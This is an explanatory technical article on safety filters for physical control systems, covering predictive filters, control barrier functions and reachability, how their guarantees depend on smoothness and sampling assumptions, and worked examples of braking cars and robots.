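# Smoothness assumptions in predictive safety filters and what breaks them

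## What a safety filter does and where it assumes smooth change

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system it acts on. If the controller proposes a safe action, the filter passes it through. Otherwise, it substitutes a safe action as close to the original as possible. The filter works the same way whether the controller is a human pilot, a hand-written program or a neural network. Engineers have used such filters in cars, aircraft, drones, walking robots and factory arms, sometimes under the names "run time assurance" or "shielding". Much of their appeal is practical, because verifying the filter gets no harder as the controller grows more complex and doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

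A safety filter has to step in while a safe alternative still exists. This requires a model of how the system moves and, in most designs, a bound on how fast it can change, so that danger develops slowly enough for the filter to respond. Cars and aircraft mostly change gradually, but the change is abrupt when a tyre hits ice, a collision occurs, a sensor detects a new obstacle, or a program deletes a file in a single call.

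### States, actions and safe sets

The *state* x is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what the system will do next. The *action* u is whatever the controller can set. The *dynamics model* f takes the current state and action and gives the next state, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), when time runs in steps, or the rate at which the state changes, ẋ = f(x, u), when time runs continuously.

For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s toward a stationary obstacle that blocks its lane. The state includes the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v. The brakes engage 0.5 s after the command and then slow the car at 6 m/s². The car covers 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 m during the delay and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m under braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop.

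At a gap of 20 m the car has hit nothing, yet it is certain to. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the constraint set, which holds every state where no harm has occurred yet, from the *safe set*, which holds the states from which the system can go on avoiding harm. A function h marks out the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the car, a suitable choice is

h(x) = d − τv − v²/12,

where τ is the part of the delay still to run: 0.5 s until the brake command, then counting down to zero. In words, h is the room that would be left over if the car began an emergency stop now.

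Under full braking this h stays constant, because each metre the car travels shortens its remaining stopping distance by a metre. A car that starts with h ≥ 0 and brakes will therefore come to rest with h ≥ 0. A set is *invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves. If every state in the set is safe, an engineer can establish that the system will stay safe by checking only that its current state is in the set. Small invariant sets are easy to find, since a parked car is safe for as long as it stays parked, but it is hard to find one large enough to let the car drive.

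### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention rule

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that filters with very different mathematics share three parts. A *monitor* checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe. A *fallback policy* is a known safe behaviour kept in reserve. An *intervention rule* determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action. In the car, the monitor computes h for the state that would follow the proposed action, the fallback policy is full braking, and the simplest intervention rule switches from the proposed action to full braking. One driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a gentler rule. When the same stopping margin falls below a threshold, the filter blends the driving policy's command with a braking command at a fixed ratio. The scheme is general enough that *From Refusal to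 Recovery* (2025) uses all three parts in guardrails for generative AI agents.

Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that covers every filter of this kind. They assume that the fallback policy can keep the system safe from its starting state. The filter allows an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, so a safe fallback exists at every later step, even if the filter never uses it.

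Smoothness is assumed in building the monitor, whose approval must be correct for every state in a continuum and stay correct between checks. The argument above takes such a monitor as given, so it does not involve slopes, speeds or continuity. The three main families of filter build the monitor differently, and each assumes smoothness at a different point.

### Three families

A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if it can use its model to find a safe plan that begins with that action. The plan must respect every limit and end within a fixed horizon in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. The search for a plan is an optimisation problem, which the proofs of the filter's guarantee analyse in detail. If the search fails, the filter can still use the rest of the previous cycle's plan. The car need never follow a plan to the end, because the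 filter searches for a new one each cycle. This approach can handle systems with many state variables, but it requires heavy computation while the system runs. It also relies on the model being accurate for the full length of the plan.

A *control barrier function* is a function h of the system's state. The filter limits how fast h can decrease so that it never falls below zero. The usual condition is ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If h is a safety margin in metres and α(h) = 0.5h, a 20 m margin may shrink at up to 10 m/s, a 2 m margin at up to 1 m/s, and a zero margin not at all. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, and for many systems this is a small problem that a computer can solve in real time. Computing ḣ uses the slope of h at every state, so the standard definition requires h to be continuously differentiable. There is no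 general method for finding such an h, and the filter checks only the present instant.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a value V(x) for every state in advance. V(x) is the closest the system will come to failure if the controller acts optimally from that state on. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) plots this set for a model car on a race track at several speeds, and the safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as the car goes faster. The computation usually runs over a grid of states whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

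*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, tested all three on a simulated upright pendulum with a weak motor and a controller that kept pushing it towards its limits. All three kept it safe. The barrier function gave smooth corrections but a noticeably smaller safe set than reachability did. The predictive filter, looking 20 steps ahead, interfered least of the practical designs but needed several orders of magnitude more computation during the run. When it looked only 2 steps ahead, it interfered more than any other design in the comparison. The simulated pendulum matched the filters' model, and its state was directly available to them, so the comparison covers computation and caution but not how each design performs when its assumptions fail.

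### What smoothness buys

All of this work assumes a bound on how much a function's output can change when its input changes. A *Lipschitz constant* is a number L such that moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L times r. With L = 3, moving the input by 0.2 moves the output by at most 0.6.

Wang and colleagues assume that the dynamics f are bounded and, for any fixed action, Lipschitz in the state, so each combination of starting state and course of action leads to exactly one future. Wabersich and colleagues ask for slightly more, a continuously differentiable f, and they also assume continuous, direct measurement of the state. That last assumption concerns the sensors, not the smoothness of the motion. It is easy to overlook, and it becomes a problem in the car example below.

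These assumptions are useful because they turn a finite number of checks into a claim about all states and all times. Suppose a test finds h = 1 at some state, and h has Lipschitz constant 2. Then h is positive at every state less than 0.5 away, and a finite grid of such tests can cover a whole bounded region. Without the bound, even a thousand positive results would not show that h is positive at the untested states between them. Hobbs and colleagues likewise note that sampling a predicted path at a finite set of moments does not strictly prove safety, because the path could leave the safe set and return between samples. A speed limit can prevent such misses. *Computation of avoidance regions for driver assistance systems* (2019) limits the time step to a fixed distance divided by the top speed, so that an obstacle cannot pass through the car unnoticed between two checks.

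Smooth motion also means that an engineer only has to check the states on a set's boundary, because a continuous path has to cross the boundary to leave the set. Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point runs along the boundary or inwards. Wabersich and colleagues note that this theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. A system that moves in steps can go from deep inside the set to outside it without landing on the boundary.

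### A car that sees the obstacle too late

Now suppose the road rises to a crest, and the obstacle first becomes visible at 15 m. The car is still travelling at 15 m/s. It covers 7.5 m during the delay and has 7.5 m left for braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 7.5) ≈ 11.6 m/s, with 60 per cent of its kinetic energy remaining. Once the obstacle is visible, no filter can prevent the collision, however good its model or fast its computer, because no available action stops the car in 15 m.

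The impact comes about 1.1 s after the obstacle comes into view, which is not unusual for hidden obstacles. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021) found that in 80 simulated collisions caused by blocked views, the two vehicles came into each other's view between 0.5 and 3.0 s before impact, with an average of 1.65 s.

A filter can prevent the crash only by acting before the obstacle is visible. If it treats the road beyond its view as possibly blocked, it will limit the car to a speed from which it can stop within 15 m, about 10.7 m/s. Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter of this type is safe for a robot in unmapped but static surroundings. The filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer stop within space already known to be free. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) simulated nearly the same crest in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, with a target speed of 15 m/s,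 braking of 5 m/s² and a view that shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. A planner that checked only visible vehicles could not stop in time. With a filter that allowed for hidden vehicles, the car stopped just short of the obstacle, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up until the filter intervened again. A planner that anticipated the shrinking view slowed down early and never needed the filter.

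Some papers state the sensing assumption explicitly. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) requires the car to sense every obstacle within a certain radius. That radius must be larger than the combined top speeds of the car and obstacle multiplied by the total duration of planning and the plan itself, plus half the car's diagonal. For the car here, with 0.5 s to plan, 2.5 s to brake and a stationary obstacle, that is 45 m plus the half-diagonal. This exceeds 26.25 m because the formula assumes top speed throughout, even during braking. At the crest the sensing assumption is false, so the guarantee that depends on it no longer holds.

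### Four kinds of break

"Abrupt change" covers several different events, and they damage different parts of a proof.

A *kink* is a point where a function is continuous but has no single slope. If the car has two obstacles near it and h measures the room to the more pressing one, h has a kink wherever the two are equally pressing. Kinks are the mildest break in smoothness because the Lipschitz bound still holds. h cannot change faster than before, so only arguments that need a slope may fail. Kinks are also common. Wang and colleagues note that reachability's value function generally has them, although over a finite horizon it stays Lipschitz if the measure of distance to failure is bounded and Lipschitz. Over an infinite horizon, it may not even be continuous.

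In a *mode switch*, the law of motion changes suddenly while the state stays continuous. For example, if the road turns to ice when the car is 30 m from the obstacle, braking might drop to 1.5 m/s². The gap and speed don't jump at that moment, but the stopping distance rises from 26.25 m to 82.5 m. The car, which could have stopped 3.75 m short of the obstacle, now needs 52.5 m more than it has.

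A *state jump* is an instantaneous change in the state itself. Suppose another vehicle rams the car from behind and its speed jumps from 15 to 18 m/s. The car now needs 36 m to stop, so a 30 m gap is no longer enough. The dynamics model may describe the motion before and after the impact correctly, but it cannot represent the impact itself, because ẋ = f(x, u) with a bounded f allows only gradual change. A model of a *hybrid system* can, because it lets the state change continuously except at instants when the mode or state jumps. Reachability methods exist for hybrid systems too.

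The crest causes a *measurement jump*, a sudden change in the filter's information about the state, whether or not the world has changed. The obstacle had been there all along, and the true gap shrank smoothly from hundreds of metres to 15, but the sensor's output changed abruptly. A faulty or spoofed sensor can produce the same jump with no obstacle present.

### A wrong model or a late warning

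The ice and the crest both end in a collision, but they need different fixes. On the ice, the filter detected the obstacle early enough but wrongly computed that 26.25 m was enough to stop, because its dynamics model overestimated the braking. A longer view of the obstacle would not have corrected that figure. At the crest, the model was accurate, but the warning came 11.25 m too late. A longer view or a lower speed would have prevented that crash.

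Hsu and colleagues use a single disturbance term for errors in both dynamics and perception, and require the filter to handle every disturbance within a stated bound. This is convenient for proofs, but it can hide which kind of error an engineer needs to fix. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) separates the two, listing fresh state estimates with justified error bounds as one requirement and feasible corrective actions as another. The two problems can overlap, as when a sensor detects ice only once the tyres touch it, so the filter gets the right model too late.

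Regulators have also had to decide which collisions a car must be able to prevent. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the United Nations rule for automated lane keeping, originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h and required sensors that reach at least 46 m ahead. With the delay and brakes assumed here, a car at that speed needs about 31.5 m to stop. The rule forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". When another vehicle cuts in, the car is required to avoid a crash only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before it entered the lane.

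## Proofs: what a predictive filter's guarantee requires

A predictive safety filter's guarantee is a proof that the filter can find a safe plan at every step. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents the filter and the proof, first for a perfectly known system and then for one learned from data. The two proofs require very different amounts of smoothness.

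### The planning problem

At step k the controller proposes an action p. The filter looks for N planned actions v(0), …, v(N−1), and the states z(0), …, z(N) they lead to, that make the change ‖p − v(0)‖ as small as possible while meeting these conditions:

- z(0) = x(k): the plan starts at the measured state.
- z(i+1) = f(z(i), v(i)): the plan follows the dynamics model.
- z(i) is in X and v(i) is in U: the plan respects the limits on states and actions.
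- (z(i), v(i)) is in M: the plan stays where the model is trustworthy.
- z(N) is in T: the plan ends in a terminal safe set, where a known fallback policy can take over.

Only v(0) reaches the system, and it equals p whenever p itself can start such a plan.

The car from the previous section is now controlled in steps of 0.5 s, and a brake command takes effect one step after the filter issues it. T contains the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle. The filter can approve "hold 15 m/s" only if the car has room for the step already under way (7.5 m), the step at the held speed (7.5 m) and full braking (18.75 m), a total of 33.75 m over seven steps. If the gap is only 30 m, the filter orders braking at about 2.9 m/s², the gentlest command that still leaves room to stop. At the next step, only full braking will stop the car in time. Changing the present action as little as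 possible can therefore take a system to the edge of what is safe, leaving no margin for error in the model.

### When the search fails

The algorithm has three branches:

1. Search for a plan of N steps. If one exists, apply its first action.
2. If none exists, search for a shorter plan, with one step fewer for every step since the last full-length success. Apply its first action.
3. If no steps remain, the system has reached T. Apply the fallback policy.

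A full-length search can fail right after one that succeeded, because the fallback policy must keep the system within its limits but need not keep it within T. Wabersich and Zeilinger's example is a pendulum with a weak motor. T is the set of states within 30° of hanging straight down and moving no faster than 30° per second, and the fallback policy is zero torque. A pendulum at 30° that is still moving outwards will swing slightly past 30° and leave T, though it is still far from the limits at −60° and 185°.

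In their survey, Wabersich and colleagues add the requirement that from every state in T, some action keeps the system in T. The filter can then drop the first action of the old plan and add one at the end that keeps the system in T. This always gives a full-length plan, so the filter doesn't need the second and third branches. The states from which the search succeeds then form an invariant set, and the engineer doesn't have to write down a formula for h.

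### The induction

Suppose that at step k the filter has a plan that meets every condition, and applies its first action, v(0). The pair (x(k), v(0)) lies in M, where the model is exact, so the system reaches the predicted state z(1). That state is in X, so the system is within its limits. From there, the remaining actions v(1), …, v(N−1) lead through z(2), …, z(N), which the filter has already checked. These actions form a valid plan of N − 1 steps, so the shorter search must succeed.

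The same argument applies at each subsequent step, so the system reaches T within N steps unless a full-length search succeeds first and restarts the count. In T, the fallback policy keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. The only remaining assumption is that the first search succeeds.

The proof uses the exact model at every step to ensure that the real state lands on z(1). It uses the terminal safe set once, at the end of the plan, to extend safety from N steps to all later time. Like the general theorem for safety filters, this proof doesn't require smoothness. It would still hold if f jumped between neighbouring states, as long as the model included the jump in the right place. However, the proof covers only the sampled instants and doesn't bound how far the state can move between them.

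### Planning with an uncertain model

Real models are not exact, so the uncertain version starts from a model fitted to data and a bound on its one-step error, which is the gap between the system's actual next state and the model's prediction. With probability at least q, the error stays within the bound at every step of the run. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least q, the system respects all its limits at every step. This is stronger than respecting them with probability q at each step separately.

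The filter still plans with one best-estimate model, but the real states now lie in a tube around the plan, and the whole tube has to fit within the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger ensure this by tightening the limits along the plan. They scale each limit to read a·x ≤ 1 and require a·z(i) ≤ 1 − m(i), where the margin m grows with i:

m(0) = 0, m(i+1) = m(i) + ε r^i, and so m(i) = ε(1 − r^i)/(1 − r).

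The engineer chooses ε, which sets how much error the margin allows for. The number r, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can correct an error. If the real system starts a small distance from the plan, some feedback rule must shrink that distance, suitably measured, to r times its previous value at each step. The filter never computes this rule, because the proof requires only that it exists. For the pendulum, r² = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, so the margin is 0.02 after one step and about 0.38 after 20. Beyond 57 steps it would exceed 1, and no plan could satisfy it.

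The induction still holds under model error because the required margin grows along the plan. Suppose a model error puts the system a distance e away from z(1). If the new plan steers back towards the old one, the deviation after i further steps is at most C r^i e, where C is a constant of the system. The old plan's state at that point met its limits with margin m(i+1), and the new plan needs only m(i). The difference, ε r^i, covers the deviation if e is small enough compared with ε.

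As long as the error stays within its bound, this argument is as certain as the one for an exact model. The probability of safety is therefore at least q, the probability that the bound holds. Wabersich and colleagues describe a simulated drone with q set at 0.9. An algorithm tuned the drone's controller over 240 flights. Some flights hit the ground without the filter, but none did with it.

The guarantee still requires smoothness, in the error bound. The filter plans only through regions where the model is accurate enough, and a slight shift in the plan must not make the possible error much larger. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore assume that the set of possible errors is Lipschitz continuous in the state and action. The larger the Lipschitz constant, the smaller the model error their theorem tolerates. At the edge of an ice patch, the error of a dry-road model jumps. A Lipschitz error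 bound that is large enough on the ice must be almost as large on the dry road right beside it, so the filter would have to treat that stretch as dangerous too.

The theorem guarantees that for every ε, a small enough model error can be tolerated, but the constants that determine how small are hard to compute. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead chose the pendulum's margins by simulating many sampled systems and checking that they respected the limits, so the simulations justify the margins and the theorem does not. With those margins, the policy learned to swing the pendulum upright within eight episodes, about 30 s of motion, and never broke a limit. The same learning policy broke limits without the filter.

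### Error growth over the horizon

There is a more obvious way to size the tube. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state, and let w be the largest one-step error. A deviation of d before a step is at most Ld + w after it. Starting from zero, the deviation after N steps is at most

w(1 + L + … + L^(N−1)) = w(L^N − 1)/(L − 1).

With w = 0.01, the bound grows as follows. The first row uses the pendulum's r instead of L to show the effect of feedback.

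| Growth factor per step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 (with feedback) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 66 |

If the limits are at 1, a constant of 1.05 requires a margin that takes up a third of the available room after 20 steps. With a constant of 1.5, the margin would be 66 times the available room, so the filter would find no acceptable plan for any action.

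A constant of 1.5 is realistic. The pendulum's published equations, with angles in radians and steps of 0.05 s, give an L of about 1.56 near the upright position. No change of units can bring L below about 1.16, and even at that value the bound after 20 steps is about 1.2. The Lipschitz constant describes how fast two nearby motions can separate when both receive the same actions. A filter that replans at every step gives them different actions, because it pushes the system back towards the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid Lipschitz estimates of the prediction error for this reason, calling them potentially "prohibitively large". The later survey states the theorem with a Lipschitz constant in place of the feedback condition, but describes the feedback condition as less conservative.

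Lipschitz margins can still work over short horizons. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* (2023) uses them for systems whose dynamics and constraints vary with time, and it allows sudden changes in time as long as f stays Lipschitz in the state. In a simulation of two liquid tanks, a larger disturbance required a shorter horizon, which kept the liquid levels closer to the terminal safe set. The optimisation software had trouble with a non-smooth term in the tank equations, so a seventh-order polynomial replaced it, and the fitting error was treated as an additional disturbance.

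### One step outside the model

All these margins assume the error stays within its bound. Suppose the car has just begun full braking from 15 m/s with 18.75 m to go, exactly the distance it needs to stop. According to the plan, the next half-second slows it to 12 m/s and leaves 12 m, again exactly enough. But the tyres cross a patch of ice during that step, and braking drops from 6 to 1.5 m/s². The car is then travelling at 14.25 m/s with 11.4 m left, and it needs 16.9 m to stop.

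The real state is no longer z(1), so the checks on z(2) and the states after it don't apply. The full-length search fails, and so does the shorter one, even though the algorithm relies on the shorter one always succeeding. Even if the road is dry from here on and the car brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 8.1 m/s.

With 60 m of clear road, the same patch of ice would have done no harm. The filter would have found a new plan from the unexpected state, and the induction would have restarted there. An unmodelled step is dangerous near the edge of the safe set, and a filter that intervenes as little as possible lets the system go there. An extra 5.5 m of margin would have covered this patch, but the car would then have to start braking 5.5 m earlier on every dry road too.

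### Recovery with soft constraints

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) addresses the case where the filter's search finds no plan. Engineers commonly "soften" the limits by letting the plan break them by an amount called slack, which the filter penalises in its search. A plan then always exists, but reusing the old plan one step later can leave the total slack unchanged, so there is no guarantee that the system will ever return within its limits.

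The 2021 scheme solves two problems at each step. The first ignores the proposed action and finds the smallest total slack,

σ(x) = min [ α s(N) + ‖s(0)‖ + … + ‖s(N−1)‖ ],

subject to the dynamics model, the limits on actions, and

g(z(i)) ≥ Δ(i) − s(i) for i < N, and h_T(z(N)) ≥ −s(N).

Here s(i) ≥ 0 is the slack at planned step i, and g measures the room left before each limit. The margins Δ(i) increase along the plan from Δ(0) = 0. h_T is a control barrier function for the terminal safe set. In discrete time, this means some action raises h_T whenever it is negative, and some action keeps it at zero or above otherwise. The second problem is the ordinary filter problem with its limits relaxed by the slacks just found.

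The slack shrinks because the required margins increase along the plan. When the filter reuses the old plan one step later, each planned state moves one place earlier in the plan, where the required margin is smaller, so any slack it had falls by up to Δ(i+1) − Δ(i). At the end of the plan, h_T guarantees that some action reduces the terminal slack, and a large enough weight α makes this reduction outweigh any new slack just before the end. The total σ therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero. With the sign convention used here, −σ is a control barrier function.

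Unlike the first induction, this proof depends on continuity. The functions f, g and h_T must be continuous, the set of available actions must be closed and bounded, and the limits must enclose a closed and bounded set however far the filter relaxes them. Under these conditions σ is continuous, because applying one state's best plan from a neighbouring state produces a path that is still close after N continuous steps, with similar slacks. Continuity also prevents σ from stalling at a positive value, because a continuous, positive rate of decrease on a closed and bounded set has a minimum above zero.

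If f jumps, two neighbouring states can have very different values of σ, and a tiny disturbance can cause a large violation. Continuity is a weaker requirement than a Lipschitz bound because it doesn't limit how steep f can be. The paper's method for constructing h_T also requires f to be twice continuously differentiable, because it starts by approximating the motion near a steady state with a linear model.

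The theorem guarantees recovery only from states where σ is below a certain level and only if no further disturbance arrives, and it does not bound the recovery time. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated an unstable linear system and a car that should stay within 2 m of a centre line. They started both outside their limits, at the edge of the region the theorem covers, and every run returned to within the limits. The result can differ under a persistent disturbance. *A Robust, Efficient Predictive Safety Filter* reports that in the two-tank simulation the 2021 scheme violated a limit and its own filter did not.

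Recovery also has to be physically possible. A car that drifts out of its lane can return, and an overheated room can cool down, but the car on the ice cannot recover. The scheme would still apply the brakes, which is better than returning no solution, but it would not prevent the collision.

### Robust and approximate versions

Didier and Zeilinger (2025), in *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems*, combined recovery with protection against persistent disturbances. They surround the plan with an error set of fixed size. A known feedback rule keeps the real state inside this set for every disturbance within a stated bound, so the margin for disturbances doesn't grow with the horizon. If a larger disturbance pushes the system outside its limits, the recovery scheme can bring it back. The designer must find the error set and the feedback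 rule explicitly, whereas with the 2018 filter the designer needed only to know that such a rule exists. The dynamics must still be continuous.

Solving two optimisation problems at every step is also slow. Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, learned an approximation of σ in advance, so that the filter only has to look one step ahead while the system runs. They approximated σ rather than the filter's choice of action because that choice can jump between neighbouring states, and a continuous approximation can be badly wrong near a jump. The function σ is continuous but not necessarily Lipschitz, so a finite grid of tests cannot certify the approximation in the way described earlier. Their theorem instead relates how far the system can stray from the safe set to the size of the approximation errors and disturbances. Wabersich,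 Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, also offer a learned approximation for speed, but their formal guarantees cover only the exact optimisation.

Most recent work keeps the induction but changes where the error bound comes from. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network that estimates its own uncertainty, and the proof requires this uncertainty to be below a fixed cap at the end of every plan. Several predictive controllers, which pursue a task while keeping the system safe, rely on the same argument. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves safety with probability 1 − δ by shifting the old plan, and notes that the strength of the result depends on the tightness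 of its error radius. *Projection-Regularized Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) recalculates the margin at every step and shows that the search keeps succeeding with probability at least 1 − δ.

Chaotic systems are a hard test for this approach because small errors grow quickly if nothing corrects them. The controller in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) uses feedback to hold the error inside a fixed tube, and the paper's theorem covers every disturbance within the stated bound. The theorem also gives an upper limit on the control effort. If this limit exceeds what the actuators can deliver, the engineer has to check separately that they never saturate.

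Some designs omit the proof. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) describes a safety filter for antibody production that learns its margin from data, and assumes that the filtered process remains stable. Wabersich and colleagues list dynamics that change during operation, for instance when a component fails, as an open problem for safety filters, and warn that a filter may become unreliable if it cannot detect such a change. A change is easier to handle when the model can include it in advance. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), for example, extends the recovery scheme to systems that switch between known linear laws of motion.

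## Proofs: how far the state can move between checks

The predictive filter's proof covers only the instants at which the filter runs. The proof for control barrier functions covers every instant, but only if the filter runs at every instant, which no computer can do. To cover the time between checks, both proofs need a bound on how far the state can move in that time.

### Why checking at intervals is not enough

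In most of the systems these proofs cover, the action enters the motion linearly. The rate of change of h then has two parts, ḣ = a(x) + b(x)u. The first part, a(x), is how fast h changes with no action, and b(x) is how strongly the action affects h. The barrier condition becomes

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

and it has to hold at all times. A digital controller measures the state every T seconds, chooses an action and holds it until the next measurement. The condition can hold at the measurement and fail a moment later, because x has changed and u has not.

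For example, a robot must stay within 10 m of a post, so h is 10 m minus its distance from the post. The robot is at the edge, where h = 0, and moves at 5 m/s at right angles to the line from the post. At that instant h isn't changing, so the condition holds. If the robot keeps its heading for 0.1 s, it ends up √(10² + 0.5²) ≈ 10.012 m from the post, 1.2 cm outside the safe set. Checking every 0.01 s still leaves an overshoot of about 0.1 mm.

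In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) simulated a cruise control and found that a car starting on the boundary of its safe set left the set at every sampling frequency they tried. They also proved that, for any tolerance d > 0, a short enough sampling period T keeps the barrier function h above −d, provided that the dynamics and the controller are Lipschitz. *Power System CBFs* (2026) similarly bounds the violation by a quantity proportional to T. A violation of 1 mm may be harmless for a robot near a post, but neither result guarantees that the system stays in its safe set.

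### The Lipschitz margin

To keep the original safe set, the filter can demand more at each check than the barrier condition requires. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate how much more. They define the safe set by h ≤ 0. With the sign of h reversed, their condition at the k-th check is

a(x_k) + b(x_k)u_k ≥ −α(h(x_k)) + ν,

where they call ν the *controller margin*. It has to be at least as large as the amount by which the surplus, a(x) + b(x)u + α(h(x)), can fall before the next check. Each term of the surplus has its own limit per unit of distance that the state moves:

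- a(x) changes by at most l_a, its Lipschitz constant.
- b(x)u changes by at most l_b u_max, the Lipschitz constant of b times the largest possible action.
- α(h(x)) changes by at most l_α, the Lipschitz constant of α(h(x)) as a function of the state.

The sum of the three is l₁. If Δ is the highest speed at which the state can move, it covers at most TΔ between checks, so the surplus falls by at most

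ν = l₁TΔ.

If the surplus starts at ν or more, it therefore stays at or above zero for the whole interval. The barrier condition then holds throughout, so the continuous-time proof applies unchanged.

For the robot near the edge, take α(h) = h. The robot moves only when commanded, so a(x) is zero. The direction to the post changes by about 0.1 per metre travelled, which at 5 m/s contributes 0.5 to l₁, and α(h) contributes 1, for a total of 1.5. With T = 0.1 s, the margin is 1.5 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.75 m/s. The robot must therefore stop approaching the edge about 0.75 m away from it to prevent an overshoot of 1.2 cm.

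*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) uses the same product of a time step, a sum of Lipschitz constants and a top speed. Its filter coordinates several robots or vehicles and describes safety with a matrix instead of a single number. The guarantee also holds when some of the robots or vehicles try to drive the system out of its safe set.

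*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) uses a condition without derivatives. The filter predicts h at the next check and requires it to exceed a buffer at least as large as the steepest slope of h times the top speed times T. If h is above the buffer at the end of the interval, it can't have been below zero earlier, because h could not have risen that far in the time left. For the robot near the post, the buffer is 1 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 m. A predictive filter could use the same buffer at each planned state to cover the time between its steps.

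### The second-derivative margin

The Lipschitz margin keeps the barrier condition true throughout the interval, which is more than safety requires. It is enough that h stays at zero or above. Breeden and colleagues therefore derive a second margin from η, a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards, so that ḧ ≥ −η between checks. After a time τ,

h(τ) ≥ h_k + ḣ_k τ − ½ητ²,

where h_k and ḣ_k are the values at the check. Suppose the filter requires

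ḣ_k ≥ −(γ/T)h_k + ½Tη,

with γ between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the first inequality gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h_k + ½ητ(T − τ).

Both terms are at least zero for every τ from 0 to T, so the system is safe throughout the interval and at the next check. The same argument then applies to the next interval.

The controller margin is now ½Tη. For the robot near the post, η is about 5²/10 = 2.5 m/s², so the margin is 0.125 m/s instead of 0.75. If γ = 1, the robot can approach to within about 1.25 cm of the edge. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is never more than half the Lipschitz one. The factor of a half arises because the change in ḣ builds up gradually over the interval, and the contribution from α disappears.

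Both margins require nearly the same smoothness. ḣ must be Lipschitz, so that its slope exists almost everywhere and is bounded. l₁TΔ multiplies the steepest slope of ḣ anywhere by the highest speed anywhere, even if the system never moves at that speed in that direction. η instead measures the curvature of h along motions the system can make, and counts only curvature that reduces h.

*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) extends the second-derivative margin to cases where the action doesn't appear in ḣ. For example, if h is the gap in front of a car, braking changes the gap only by changing the speed. The paper builds a new function from h and its derivatives, in which the action does appear, and applies the margin to that function. Tightening several safety conditions at once can leave no action that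 satisfies them all, so the paper also adds variables that relax the conditions while preserving invariance.

### What the margins cost

Breeden and colleagues compared the margins in a simulation of a unicycle, a robot that drives forwards and steers. The robot had to pass an obstacle of radius 10 at a speed of up to 5, with a check every 0.1 s. Besides the controller margin, they computed the *physical margin*, the highest value of h at which the filter may stop h from falling any further. The physical margin depends on α, so the table gives the smallest value it can approach with any permitted α.

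| Bound | Controller margin, T = 0.1 | Physical margin, T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (oldest) | 1.3 × 10^50 | over 10^40 | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz, l₁TΔ | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Direct worst case | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative, ½Tη | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The oldest bound comes from work on robotic grasping. It limits the distance travelled between checks to (Δ/l₂)(e^(l₂T) − 1), where l₂ = l_a + l_b u_max. This allows the state's speed to grow exponentially from Δ, although Δ is already the top speed. When l₂T is small, the bound is almost the same as TΔ, the distance covered at top speed. For the unicycle, l₂T is about 114, so the exponential is more than 10^49. The direct worst case needs no Lipschitz constants. It is the largest fall in the surplus found by searching the states reachable before the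 next check.

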